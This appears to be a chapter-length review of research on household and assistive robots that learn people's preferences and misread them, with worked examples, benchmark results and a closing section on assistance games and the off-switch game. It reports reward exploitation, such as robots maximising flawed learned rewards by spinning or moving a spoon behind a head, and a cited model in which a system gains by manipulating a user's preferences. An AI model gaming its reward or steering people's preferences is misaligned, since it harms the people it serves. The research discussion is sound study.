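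Finally, designers may have *foreseen the kind of accident but not the particular case*. Their list of hazards might include the robot throwing away something the resident still wanted, without mentioning tablets or phone calls. Most mistakes by household robots probably belong here, if only because a broad enough description, such as "the robot may do something harmful", covers nearly everything. But a description that broad doesn't help designers prevent accidents. The important question is how specifically they could have described the hazard while they still had time to act on it. Courts must also choose how specifically to describe an accident when they decide what a manufacturer should have foreseen.

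How specific they could have been depends partly on how learned preferences go wrong, and researchers understand several of the ways quite well.

### A feature the robot does not have

Suppose the clearing robot's features are the type of vessel, where it stands, how full it is and how long ago someone last touched it. No set of weights on these features can express a wish to keep medicine. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) studied this problem, in which the person's real preference isn't among the robot's candidates, in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. Keeping a weighted set of candidates doesn't solve it, because Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with one another, and their probabilities add up to 1 even if every candidate is wrong.

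The robot may also learn something false when the person tries to correct it. In one example, a robot arm carries a cup at the wrong angle, and the only feature the robot considers is height above the table. A person pushes the arm to set the cup upright. The push also changes the height a little, so the robot infers that the person wanted a different height.

Bobu and colleagues' remedy is to let the robot estimate β, the measure of how reliably the person picks the better option, instead of fixing it in advance. Suppose the robot reaches for a glass of clear liquid on ten evenings. The resident stops it on the five evenings when the glass holds medicine and lets it carry on when the glass holds water. Without a feature for the contents, all ten evenings look the same to the robot. If clearing is worth 1 to the resident and leaving the glass is worth 0, then β = 2 gives this record a probability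 of 0.88⁵ × 0.12⁵, or about 0.000013. With β = 0 the probability is 0.5¹⁰, which is about 77 times higher. The estimate of β therefore falls, and the robot can take this as a sign that none of its candidates explains the resident. (The method fixes the overall size of the weights. Otherwise the robot could explain the same record by supposing that the resident hardly cares.)

To test this, 12 people guided a robot arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee past a laptop to a table. In one task, they had to keep the cup away from the laptop. The robot had a feature for this, and 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave it high confidence in the right candidate. When people kept the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, its confidence in every candidate was correctly low. But from a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided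 the laptop, and the robot became confident that these people were protecting the laptop.

In a later study, 12 other people pushed the arm to correct it while it moved. When the correction concerned a feature the robot lacked, a robot that estimated β ended up closer to the path people were trying to teach than one with a fixed β. When the robot had the feature, the two did about equally well. Participants noticed fewer unwanted changes when the robot estimated β, but they didn't rate it as better at the task or at understanding them. This is roughly what one would expect, because the method keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing but doesn't give it the missing feature.

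### A feature that came along by accident

A robot can also have the right features available but value the wrong ones. The resident cleared glasses because they were no longer in use, but the cleared glasses in the log had usually also stood untouched for a while. A robot that learns to clear untouched glasses may therefore take one in which a tablet is still dissolving.

The standard illustration is a video game called CoinRun, which *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes. During training the coin was always on the right, so agents could learn to run right instead of learning to get the coin.

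Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found similar errors in simulated care tasks from *Assistive Gym* (Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues, 2019). In the feeding task, a robot brings a spoon of small balls, which stand for food, to a person's mouth. In the scratching task, it has to find a random spot on the person's right arm and scratch it with small motions, using less than 10 newtons of force.

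The data were comparisons between pairs of runs, not observed behaviour, and involved no human participants. A program generated runs of varying quality, and a reward function the researchers had chosen determined which run in each pair was better. A neural network learned a reward function from 52,326 of these comparisons, and a robot then trained on that learned function.

| | Feeding | Itch scratching |
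|---|---|---|
| New comparisons that the learned reward function got right | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success of a robot trained on the learned reward function | 60.3% | 1.3% |
| Success of a robot trained on the true reward function | 99.0% | 97.0% |

The training itself had worked. The learned reward function scored the poor feeder at 277 and the good one at 124, so the robot was doing what the function rewarded.

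In the feeding task, the error came from how the function measured distance. Nearly all the runs approached the mouth from the front. If distance in front of the mouth counts as positive, the runs showed that 10 cm is better than 20 and 0 is better than 10. The rules "closer is better" and "a lower number is better" both fit this equally well. They give different results only behind the mouth, where the number is negative. The network had learned the second rule, so the robot moved the spoon towards the person's head and even behind it.

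Tien and colleagues greatly improved performance on a simpler reaching task by deleting the irrelevant features. This didn't help with feeding, because the network had misused a relevant feature, the distance to the mouth. In the scratching task, the network gave too much weight to the movement of two joints, and the robot turned the end of its arm in circles near the itch. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added a ready-made feature indicating that the robot had scratched, but they could add it only because they knew what was missing.

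In a separate feeding experiment, leaving the food out of the reward function's input features cut the robot's success rate from 97% to 4%. The robot still brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way.

Ordinary testing gave little warning of this. Some reward functions that got 99.5% of held-out comparisons right produced worse robots than others that got 98.5% right. The held-out comparisons came from the same kinds of runs as the training data, and hardly any of those runs went behind the head.

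Robots that learn by watching may not make exactly the same mistakes. If a person always stops the spoon at the mouth when they could move it further, that is some evidence that moving it further isn't better. An inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) system can use that evidence, but only if its designers included moving the spoon further as one of the person's options.

### A feature that never varied

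Every glass of clear liquid in the robot's log held water, so nothing the robot saw depended on how the resident feels about other clear liquids.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) examines the same problem for reward functions that designers write by hand. In its example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She has only dirt paths and lawns in mind, and she writes a reward function that works well for them. When the robot later comes to lava, it drives straight in because the reward function doesn't penalize lava.

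*Inverse reward design* treats the reward function Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants, not as the definition of it. The robot assumes that the better a reward function makes it behave, by her true standards, in the environment she had in mind, the more likely she is to write it. If that environment has no lava, valuing lava at −10, 0 or 10 leads to the same route. Her reward function therefore gives no evidence for one of these values over another, and the robot remains uncertain about lava.

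A robot that is unsure of the value of lava still has to choose a route. Suppose crossing one square of lava saves four steps worth −1 each. If the three possible values of lava are equally likely and average 0, crossing is worth 4 on average, so the robot should cross. If it plans for the worst value, −10, crossing is worth 4 − 10 = −6, so it should go round. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use worst-case planning, which kept their robot off the lava in simulation.

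Ramachandran and Amir's proof in favour of averaging doesn't help here, because the probabilities are in doubt. A prior centred on zero makes anything unknown as likely to be very good as very bad, and few people would believe that about lava or about pouring away someone else's drink. Worst-case planning is cruder, but it doesn't require the right prior.

The drawback is that the robot also avoids good things it didn't expect, such as a pot of gold. In a kitchen, it would leave every new mug on the table. Worst-case planning also needs a reference point that counts as zero under every candidate. If this is the robot's starting state, a very uncertain robot stays where it is. That default is sensible when the robot faces a glass of unknown liquid, but bad when a pan is boiling over.

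In a harder version of the experiment, the robot had no feature for lava and received 50 raw sensor readings for each square. It still mostly avoided the lava when the reward function used those readings directly. It did much worse when a classifier sorted every square into dirt, grass or target and the reward function used only those labels. The robot then had to work out which rewards for the raw readings matched behaviour planned from the labels, and how uncertain to be about them. A robot that followed Alice's reward function did worse too, because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as target. Similarly, a vision system that labels the medicine "glass of water" removes the evidence before the reward function can use it.

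### Situations the robot creates

A robot that looks for the highest score tends to produce unfamiliar situations as well as come across them. In Tien and colleagues' experiments, the learned reward functions were roughly right for states like those in the data, but training a robot to maximize them pushed it into other states, where they gave scores that were much too high. In the reaching task, for instance, the data contained a slight link between joint speed and success, and the robot ended up folding its arm and spinning as fast as it could. A mistake about states that are rare in the data can therefore dominate what the robot does.

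Robots also change the home, partly because the same action has different results when a stronger arm performs it. Residents then change their own habits. After losing one dose, the resident may start dissolving tablets in the bathroom, where the robot has never watched anyone clear up.

What the resident wants can also change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models people whose reward functions change over time, possibly because of what an AI system does. In the paper's example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who currently values this at −100. Seeing them would turn him into a believer, who values it at 100 each time. A system that scores every step by what Bob wants at that step gets −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 over three steps, so its best policy is to convert him.

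Using Bob's initial preferences throughout avoids that incentive. But if Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the system learns what he wants, its best policy is to keep showing them to him, even if he would otherwise have lost interest. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's preferences should count. Each either risks rewarding influence that the person wouldn't want or is so cautious that it would have the system do nothing in many settings.

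We can't tell from the numbers alone which Bob the system should serve. A robot might coax a resident through hand exercises that they hate at first and later value. The same figures, −100 and 100, could describe this case, and many families would be glad the robot did it.

Designers can no longer claim that they didn't foresee this kind of influence, since the robot's incentive for it follows from a few lines of arithmetic, but they may still be unable to predict which of a particular resident's habits a robot will change.

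### Assumptions that nobody can fully check

Santoro, Marino and Tamburrini (2008) argue more generally, in *Learning robots interacting with humans*, that a robot can learn successfully from experience only if certain background hypotheses hold, and that these hypotheses are conjectures. They argue that this limits how well anyone can predict or control what a learning robot will do around people.

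A simple navigating robot in Datteri, Hosni and Tamburrini (2005), *Machine Learning from Examples*, shows how choosing a learning rule involves an assumption about the environment. The robot adjusts its own settings as it moves, supposedly with no knowledge of the world. When obstacles block it from its goal, one learning rule makes it keep farther away from them and wander more. This works well if the obstacles stand in clusters, because the robot eventually gets around them. If they are spread evenly with narrow gaps, keeping farther away prevents it from ever finding a way through, and the opposite rule works better.

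Robots that learn preferences depend on assumptions about the person too. In *Simultaneously learning intentions and preferences during physical human-robot cooperation*, van der Spaa, Kober and Gienger (2024) built an arm that helps someone move an object and learns which route they like. Their method assumes that the robot knows every goal the person might have, and that the person acts consistently when pursuing any one of them. The robot assigns probabilities only to the goals on its list, so if the person wants something else, it will still attribute one of those goals to them.

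Mathematical guarantees don't remove the difficulty. *Learning robots and human responsibility* (Marino and Tamburrini, 2006) discusses a theory that identifies problems where a learner will be "probably approximately correct", meaning that its error rate is very likely to be small. The theory assumes that at least one of the learner's candidate rules is close to the right one and that the examples contain no mistakes. It also doesn't limit how bad the rare errors are. A robot that clears three glasses a day and is wrong once in a thousand times makes about one mistake a year, and that mistake could be clearing away a half-finished glass of water or a dose of heart medicine.

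Engineers test a robot on examples that it didn't train on. A good result is reassuring only if those examples represent what the robot will meet later. Marino and Tamburrini argue that justifying this assumption is as hard as justifying any inference from past cases to future ones, which philosophers call the *problem of induction*. The robot's good record can't justify the assumption, because relying on that record also assumes that the future will be like the past.

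This argument shows that designers can't be certain, but not that the errors are unforeseeable. The problem of induction applies equally to bridges and vaccines, and people still expect engineers to anticipate a flood. Stating a background hypothesis makes its failure easier to foresee, because once somebody writes down "every clear liquid on the table is water", the obvious next step is to ask what else the liquid could be.

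A better objection is that foreseeing a possibility helps little if nobody can tell how likely it is. In *Explorative Experiments*, Schiaffonati (2022) calls this *severe uncertainty*, incomplete knowledge that is hard to express even as a probability. Her example is a team of robots searching a damaged building for victims. They can have long-range sensors and move slowly, or short-range sensors and move fast, and nobody can work out beforehand which will do better. She adds that designers struggle to predict performance even in settings only slightly different from those they have tested, and that predicting it without experimenting there is almost impossible.

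Most of the errors discussed here seem to be cases of severe uncertainty. The designers of the clearing robot could have foreseen that it might discard medicine, but they couldn't have calculated how often. They could have learned a good deal by staging a few evenings with tablets, keys in cups and false teeth in glasses. Few people would have predicted the spoon behind the head from the comparisons, but one simulated run revealed it without hurting anyone. If reasonable care includes such trials, many errors that nobody would think of in advance are still foreseeable. However, Schiaffonati notes that it is often unclear why some results from simulation carry over to the real world, which limits what simulated trials can show.

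### Noticing that something is unfamiliar

Designers who can't list every case might instead build a robot that detects when it meets one they didn't anticipate. A falling estimate of β is one signal, but Bobu and colleagues point out that it can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of behaviour, so the estimate could also fall because a resident is tired or still learning what they like. The signal also weakens as the robot's set of candidate reward functions grows. A robot with three features soon runs out of candidates that could explain what the person did, while one with a large neural network can nearly always find one that fits. The second robot would need much more data, and more varied data, to discover that no single function fits all of it.

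Another approach is to penalize the robot for straying from the states in the training data. When Tien and colleagues tried this, the robot did even worse, because it could exploit the penalty too.

Watching people for longer doesn't necessarily help, as Villin and colleagues' 2026 proof about transfer implies. If no glass in the log ever held medicine, another year of similar evenings would make the robot better at clearing glasses but teach it nothing about medicine.

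All these methods also work only if the unfamiliar thing looks unfamiliar. The dissolved tablet was invisible, and the glass stood where glasses usually stand. The robot had no reason to hesitate unless its designers had given it a way to find out what was in the glass, or a rule against pouring away anything it couldn't identify.

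## What has happened with assistive arms, feeding robots and household robots

A real robot arm has made a mistake comparable to the one in the invented case of the medicine in the glass. In *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020), people taught an arm to carry a cup of coffee by steering the arm with a joystick. They wanted the cup upright, but the controls tilted it whenever the arm crossed the table. A robot using a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) learned from these demonstrations to tilt the cup.

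### Mistaking a limit for a wish

The mistake comes from assuming, as most IRL methods do, that someone teaching an arm could have shown it any path the arm is able to follow. Jeon and colleagues warned in the same year that a wrong guess about a person's options might make the inference worse. The coffee is a clear example, because a method that assumes the person could have kept the cup level will infer that they probably wanted to spill it.

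Suppose a user can only spill either 75% or all of the coffee, and spills 75%. The robot considers two reward functions, one equal to the share of the coffee kept and the other to the share spilled, and β is 4. If the robot assumes the user could have spilled 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, this demonstration shifts the odds by a factor of 7.4 towards wanting to spill. If it knows the user could only have spilled 75 or 100%, the demonstration shifts the odds by a factor of 2.7 towards wanting to keep the coffee. Starting from even odds, three such demonstrations leave a robot with the wrong list of options at 400 to 1 in favour of spilling, and a robot with the right list at 20 to 1 against it.

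Designers can't list a person's abilities exactly, so Jonnavittula and Losey studied whether it is better for a robot to overestimate or underestimate them. They proved that, if the user always takes the best option they have, a robot that overestimates the user's options can become certain of the wrong reward function, while one that underestimates them can at worst learn nothing. If the robot's model includes only the path the user demonstrated, that path is the best under every reward function, so the demonstration doesn't change the robot's estimate of what the user wants.

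More demonstrations reveal the user's limits only slowly, because people who are trying to keep a cup upright seldom show the robot anything worse than a tilt. If β = 5 and the user can only tilt the cup or flip it over, the chance of seeing a flip in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%. Jonnavittula and Losey's robot therefore generates worse alternatives itself. It adds small random errors to the user's path, or works out where the arm would have gone if the user had given fewer commands or changed them less often. A slightly tilted cup is fairly upright compared with the cup on those paths, so the robot infers that the user was trying to keep it upright.

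They tested this on ten students, who used a two-axis joystick to steer an arm with seven joints. Besides the coffee task, the students had to stack a marker while the experimenters added noise to the arm's motion, and drop rubbish into a bin behind an obstacle without being able to rotate the gripper. After three to five demonstrations of each task, the new method came closer to the intended reward function than either a standard Bayesian method or one that only added random errors. The students also preferred the new method.

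The experimenters built the students' difficulties into the controls. This is a fair test of the mathematics, but it is weaker evidence about people who depend on such an arm, whose strength may vary over a day. The method could also make the opposite mistake, because it treats whatever the user did as close to the limit of their ability. If someone tilts the cup on purpose, perhaps to drink through a short straw, the robot might keep holding it upright.

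### How much control people want

A robot can learn little about what a person wants in general from a single task. Woodworth and colleagues (2018), in *Preference Learning in Assistive Robotics*, proposed *observational repeated IRL*, in which a robot looks for preferences that a person brings to many different tasks. The robot only watches, whereas Amin and colleagues' learner acts and waits for the person to correct it. Woodworth and colleagues tried the method in the setting of prehabilitation, exercise that prepares people for surgery, and its predictions of the user's behaviour improved with more data. But a robot can predict behaviour well and still be wrong about the person's preferences, as in the example of the kettle and the dull exercises.

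An arm can also start helping before the user's goal is clear. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015), Javdani and colleagues treated each movement of the controls as evidence about which object the user was reaching for. Their robot then moved in whatever way would help most on average across the likely goals. Users finished faster and steered less than with a method that predicts a single goal and blends the robot's motion with theirs. But their ratings were mixed, because some felt they had lost control in exchange for speed.

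In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2020) found that people with mobility impairments did not prefer a partly autonomous feeding robot to one that left more of the task to them. People also preferred to control the robot by voice when they ate alone and through a web page when they ate with others. A robot that had learned their preferences only from meals eaten alone would therefore get their preferences in company wrong.

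Nanavati and colleagues (2025) took a feeding robot out of the laboratory, including into one user's home for five days. Things went wrong that nobody had planned for, and users could often rescue the meal because they were able to change how much the robot did by itself. A reward function that counts only time and effort would treat that control as a cost. (In the simulated feeding tests where a misread reward function sent the spoon behind the head, nobody was there to take over.)

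### Three levels of initiative

A person who steers an arm decides when it starts, but *Robots That Take Initiative* (Patel and Chernova, 2026) studies robots that decide for themselves what needs doing. It distinguishes three levels of assistance by what the robot knows. A *reactive* robot knows both the goal and exactly how the person will pursue it, which is realistic only in rigid settings such as some factory work. A *collaborative* robot knows the goal but has to work out how the person will pursue it. An *unprompted* robot knows neither. The robot that poured away the medicine was unprompted, since nobody had asked it to clear up.

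Patel and Chernova concentrate on unprompted assistance because it is the only level that fully spares people the work of delegating. They measure a robot's contribution by comparing two versions of the same period, one with the robot and one without it:

contribution = added value of the goals the person completes − added cost of everyone's actions

A robot can do well on this measure by taking over a chore or giving the person time for something they would otherwise have missed. It does badly when the person has to undo what it did.

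Researchers had usually tested such robots on recordings. A program is given part of a recording of somebody's morning, predicts that the cereal bowl will go to the table at 8:10, and is marked correct if it does. The prediction has no effect on the rest of the recording. In a real kitchen, a robot that acts on a wrong prediction leaves the bowl somewhere unexpected, and the resident has to deal with it.

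### A user who can react

To include those reactions, Patel and Chernova built a test in VirtualHome, a household simulator. It covers three simulated households over several weeks, with routines taken from crowdsourced descriptions of people's days. The only actions are moving objects. In one example day's log, the resident makes 68 moves, starting with the toothpaste at 6:20 and ending with a guitar at 20:50.

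The test uses two kinds of simulated user. A scripted user ignores the robot. If the robot has left the cereal bowl on the counter, this user carries it from there to the table at the usual time. For an adapting user, a language model (GPT-4o mini) selects the response, which can be to leave the object where the robot put it, return it, or take it straight to where the user will need it next.

Patel and Chernova tested their own system, GAP, alongside a language model with a simple prompt and two earlier systems, SLaTe-PRO and STREAK, which learn routines and predict where objects will go next. The F1 score in the table combines the share of the robot's actions that were right with the share of the user's moves that the robot took over. A perfect score is 1. Net moves saved are the moves the user could skip minus those the user made to put things back, as a percentage of the moves the user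 would have made alone.

| System | F1 on recordings | F1 with adapting user | Net moves saved, adapting user | Net moves saved, scripted user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 0.634 | 0.216 | 2.1% | 16.6% |
| STREAK | 0.677 | 0.002 | −159.9% | 20.3% |
| Prompted language model | – | 0.076 | −174.5% | 19.5% |
| GAP | – | 0.388 | 17.7% | 30.8% |
| Program that knows the user's next moves | – | 0.617 | 44.4% | 51.3% |

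STREAK scored better on recordings but was almost never right with the adapting user. On the example day of 68 moves, a net saving of −159.9% would mean about 109 extra moves. Even this figure depends on a limit of two actions per time step, which Patel and Chernova imposed because STREAK's behaviour would otherwise have run out of control with the adapting user.

The results with the scripted user look much better, partly because that user never puts anything back. The harm shows up instead in how often the user had to fetch an object from where the robot had left it, which was for 48.3% of moves with STREAK and 10.1% with GAP.

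GAP's 17.7% would be about 12 moves on the example day. Perfect foresight would save only 30, because people often move several things in quick succession and the robot can't move them all first. Patel and Chernova designed both the test and the system that did best on it, and they chose GAP's confidence threshold by how well it scored, so other groups may find a smaller advantage. The drop in the earlier systems' scores is probably a more reliable result, since both lost most of their score with either kind of user.

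### How mistakes feed on themselves

Suppose the kitchen robot puts the resident's bowl in the sink before breakfast. The robot's data has no example of the bowl being there at that hour, so its next prediction is less reliable. The resident then takes the bowl out, which also isn't part of any routine the robot has seen. Every five days, each system in the simulation retrained on all past data, including the robot's own moves and the user's corrections, so a robot can end up learning a routine that it helped to create.

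Patel and Chernova give a simple model of the first part of this loop. The robot starts with some error rate, and each error raises the rate by a fixed amount because it leaves the home less like what the robot has learned. If the rate starts at 5% and each error adds one percentage point, the robot gets every step wrong after 95 errors. That takes about 310 steps on average, although the first error alone takes 20. The model assumes that nothing brings the error rate back down, so it shows how errors could build up, not that they will in every robot.

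The evidence on retraining is mixed. In a separate test with the scripted user, the robots watched without acting until the last five days, so their training data contained none of their own actions. SLaTe-PRO then saved 24.2% of moves instead of 16.6%, and GAP saved 36.1% instead of 30.8%, so training on data that included their own actions had evidently made both worse. STREAK did worse in this test, saving 0.4% instead of 20.3%, perhaps because its designers built it to keep learning as a household changes.

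Patel and Chernova tried to remedy this by deleting the robot's rejected actions from the data and training only on what the user did or accepted. Net savings fell by 14.3 percentage points, and the share of disrupted moves rose by 19.1 points. They suspect this happened because the cleaned data describe a home without robot mistakes, but the robot will make mistakes in actual use.

GAP copes better partly because it separates goals from movements. A language model sorts the log into activities such as "cereal or oatmeal breakfast", and the system learns the usual steps of each one. If the user eats at the counter one morning, the activity is still breakfast, and the robot can predict that the bowl will need washing. GAP also learns how early the user welcomes its help and how often the user accepts each kind of placement. When the user undoes a placement, GAP avoids repeating it for a short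 while.

### What an undone action costs

These figures count every move equally, whoever makes it and whatever the object is. That assumption matters a great deal for someone with a weak arm. When GAP helped the adapting user with an activity already under way, 62% of its actions were right. If the user had to undo each of the others, 100 actions would save the user 62 moves and add 38. The robot would then save effort only if undoing a mistake took less than about 1.6 times (62/38) the effort of an ordinary move. For activities the user had not yet begun, 53% of its actions were right, and the limit is about 1.1.

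In general, if undoing a mistake takes c times as much effort as the help saves, the robot should act only when its chance of being right is above c/(1 + c). This threshold is 50% when the two efforts are equal and 83% when undoing the mistake takes five times as much. The resident may be unable to reach a glass that the robot has put on the top shelf, and cannot recover medicine that it has poured away. Nothing short of certainty would justify a move like that if it saves only a few steps to the sink.

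The adapting user is also not much like a person. It is instructed to minimize its own effort and to undo a robot's action only if leaving things alone would do harm or if it has no foreseeable use for the object. For instance, it leaves the remote control by the television but puts a raw steak back in the fridge. It never gets annoyed or starts leaving things in another room to keep them away from the robot.

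Patel and Chernova point out that someone whose robot makes the toast and hash browns might use the time to cook an omelette instead of scrambled eggs. A robot that has learned only the old breakfast can't help with the omelette. Users in their simulation can bring a planned activity forward but can't add a new one, so the test leaves out what may be the best reason for having such a robot, which is that it gives people time to do something new. Patel and Chernova say that finding out how people adapt would take long studies in real homes.

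People also disagree about which help they would like. In *RobotEQ 3.0* (Zhang, Che and colleagues, 2026), ten people looked at 1,800 pictured situations and chose among five reasonable things a robot might do in each. Their choices differed widely. In a scene with a wheelchair user at a crowded tourist attraction, most of the AI models tested predicted that the robot should act as a tour guide. One participant wanted it to keep the person safe, tell them about accessible routes and facilities, and get their consent before helping.

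Questionnaire answers about personality, trust in robots and the like improved the predictions of all 18 models, by 2 to 17 points out of 100. The comparison overstates this gain, because it uses whichever set of answers worked best for each combination of model and participant. Models sometimes predicted less well with a participant's whole profile than with part of it. The sample also exaggerates how much people differ, since the researchers recruited twenty people and kept the ten whose answers differed most. Participants also chose actions for a robot in pictures, rather than living with one.

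### When the routine changes

A robot that has correctly learned one person's habits still has to notice when those habits change. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory*, recorded one person's breakfast and desk routine on five days, for about four minutes a day. The right help depended on the stage of the routine. If there is an empty bowl on the desk, the robot should bring cereal when the person has just sat down and clear the bowl away when they have finished.

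At the end of each day, a vision-language model, which processes images and text, reviewed the recording and revised a written description of the routine. The description listed the stages, the signs that one stage had ended and the next had begun, and the help needed at each stage. With five days of experience, the system offered the right help after about one second, down from about five. But it also became more likely to offer help when the person had only picked something up for a moment. Lee and colleagues say it would often be better to ask in such ambiguous cases, but their system can't ask.

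The researchers then switched to a different routine, in which the person took vitamins instead of eating cereal. On the first day, the system with the old memory recognized fewer chances to help than one with no memory. After one overnight revision of its memory, it caught up with a system that had started learning the new routine from scratch. When the researchers left the old memory unchanged, the system did worse than one with no memory on all five days.

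A day of bad help may be tolerable when the robot brings cereal to someone who wanted vitamins, but less so if the change in routine is a new prescription. The quick recovery also came in easy conditions, with a single user, a complete switch in routine and what Patel and Chernova call a test on recordings. Nobody in the recordings reacted to the robot's suggestions, so the test can't show whether its mistakes would have changed the person's routine again.

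The arm itself was another source of error. When Lee and colleagues had it carry out the six chores, it succeeded in 41 of 60 attempts. It put the cereal by the person nine times out of ten, but succeeded with the milk only three times. A resident who sees the milk fall over can't easily tell whether the robot misjudged what they wanted or just lost its grip, and a correction meant for one mistake would teach the robot the wrong lesson if it had made the other.

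### Suggesting help and being told what to do

*PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) uses observation only to decide what to suggest. It compares the tasks a person does alone with the tasks they ask a robot to do. A vision-language model rates each task on 15 physical and mental demands, such as reaching overhead, grip strength and memory, and a simple statistical model learns which demands are associated with requests for help. When the person says something vague, the robot offers its best guesses and the person picks one.

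This makes better use of a person's limits than most IRL does. If the resident with the weak arm never takes anything from the top shelf but often asks the robot to, the system infers that they want help with reaching. A robot that only watched what the resident did for themselves might infer that they had no use for anything up there. The comparison still depends on the assumption that people don't want help with the things they do alone, but someone may wash up by hand every evening because they don't realise the robot could do it.

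The researchers tested the system with videos of a user who avoided one of three things: reaching up, bending down or lifting heavy objects. The user then said "help me with the laundry". In 29 of 30 trials, at least one of the system's top two suggestions suited that pattern and helped to get the washing machine started. For the user who didn't bend, it usually suggested picking a sock up off the floor. Without its model of the user's preferences, neither suggestion fitted the pattern in 7 of 10 trials about reaching and 6 of 10 about lifting.

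Some suggestions made no sense, such as emptying an empty dryer or putting the detergent on top of a washer that had the dryer stacked above it. Because the user had to choose, such errors would be briefly irritating but leave nothing to clean up. The system took about a minute to make its suggestions. Using less computation reduced this to 20 to 24 seconds, but the number of successful trials fell from 29 to 25. Aliasghari and Nejat have yet to test the system with users from outside the research team.

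In *CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people tell the robot what they like, and it uses these stored preferences when they later say only "make me a sandwich". All 24 steps that it chose from memory were right. After the user told it that they had changed their mind about what they ate, 20 of 24 were right. Because people state their preferences, the robot doesn't have to infer them from behaviour, but it can still fail to replace an old preference with a new one.

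Wang and colleagues also told the robot that a user was vegetarian and let it expect a carrot under the lid of a pan. When it lifted the lid and found meat, it corrected its record of the scene and served nothing. A robot that only copied past lunches might have put the meat in the bowl. But this was a single demonstration, and it relied on the robot recognizing meat by sight, which would not have been possible with the dissolved tablet.

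A robot that chooses the right task can still move unsafely. In 900 simulated episodes, a program with safety training broke a rule about contact 52.6% of the time. Adding a filter cut this to 6.1%. The filter predicts where the gripper and the object in it are about to go, and blocks movements that come too close to an obstacle. The robot finished its task without breaking a rule in 25.6% of episodes with the filter, compared with 25.3% without it. In most of the episodes that the filter made safe, the robot didn't finish its task. Near a person's face, an unfinished task is better than unsafe contact, but a person who relies on the robot to eat would still go without the meal.

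### Reading people's reactions

A robot has to detect that something is wrong before it can back off. Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, put a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks, with no experimenter present. They programmed it to make occasional errors, such as forgetting the cup, and it made others they had not planned. In 39 sessions with 49 people, it made 43 errors, and people visibly reacted to all but one.

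These reactions are hard to tell from everything else people do. People smiled after 60% of errors, but they also smiled in 62% of sessions at moments when nothing had gone wrong. They grimaced or stepped in to help the robot only after errors, grimacing after 21% of them and helping after 44%. But the robot couldn't recognize the help, and some attempts to help caused further errors. Some people also mistook correct behaviour for an error, for instance when the robot picked up two cups at once to keep the coffee from burning their hands.

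Reactions also came late, on average 19 seconds after the error first became visible, which would be too late to keep a dose of medicine from going down the sink. Groups said something informative about 96% of the errors they saw, while people alone did so for only 15%. Over repeated visits, some users stopped paying attention and looked at their phones or walked off while the robot worked.

A hallway full of students is a poor model of a home, and Stiber and colleagues did not study whether a robot could learn preferences from these reactions. Still, many people who need a household robot live alone and would see it every day. A robot that takes their silence for approval would probably misread them often, especially once they have given up correcting it.

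### Robots in homes in 2026

Few of the robots in these studies have worked in anyone's home. Commercial home robots are now available, but they don't necessarily act on anything they have learned about the people they work for. In July 2026 Tau Robotics announced a pilot service in San Francisco, open to 1,000 households at $30 an hour. According to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*, its robots vacuum, wipe kitchen counters and take out the rubbish, and each costs $50,000 to make. Experts told CBS News that wider adoption would take years.

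People control these robots remotely. A reporter who hired them for MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026) described operators watching live video of the flat from Tau's headquarters, a few miles away. Tau is open about using human operators and says the price is low because it wants the data. When one of these robots puts a cup in the wrong cupboard, it is probably because an operator didn't know where the cup belonged.

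The papers on the 2026 experiments report no injuries caused by robots, but there was little opportunity for any. Patel and Chernova used simulated users, Zhang and colleagues showed participants pictures, and most of the tests with real robot arms involved light objects on a table. These experiments can't show how often a robot would hurt someone at home because it had misread their preferences.

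Tau keeps its footage indefinitely to train future models unless the customer asks Tau to delete it. A robot trained on the footage would learn from what the operators did, which reflects both what the customer wanted and what the operators thought a stranger's kitchen should look like. Residents also behave differently when they know about the camera. Before the robots came, the MarketWatch reporter put away the mail, closed off the bedroom and bathroom, and taped printer paper over framed personal photographs. A system that inferred preferences from the state of that room could mistake these precautions for how the reporter normally likes to keep it.

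## When a robot should ask, defer or follow fixed rules

A robot that misreads what someone wants does the most harm when it acts without checking. To prevent this, researchers mainly propose building robots that stay uncertain about what the person wants and treat their reactions as evidence. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016) gave this idea its standard form, now usually called an *assistance game*. A person and a robot act in the same world and share one reward function, but only the person knows what it is. Sharing it gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, so the designer doesn't have to program either as a separate goal.

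### Why deferring can pay

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a very small assistance game in which a robot is considering one action. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to either let it go ahead or switch it off. If the robot is off, nothing happens, and that outcome has a value of 0.

Suppose the kitchen robot finds a pile of old papers on the table and considers throwing them out. It estimates a 0.6 probability that the resident wants them gone, in which case throwing them out is worth +3, and a 0.4 probability that the resident still needs them, in which case it is worth −3. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 3 = 0.6 on average. If the robot asks first and the resident always judges correctly, it throws the papers out only when they aren't needed, and the average is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0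 = 1.8. Deferring to the resident therefore gains 1.2 on average, which is the expected loss that the resident's veto prevents.

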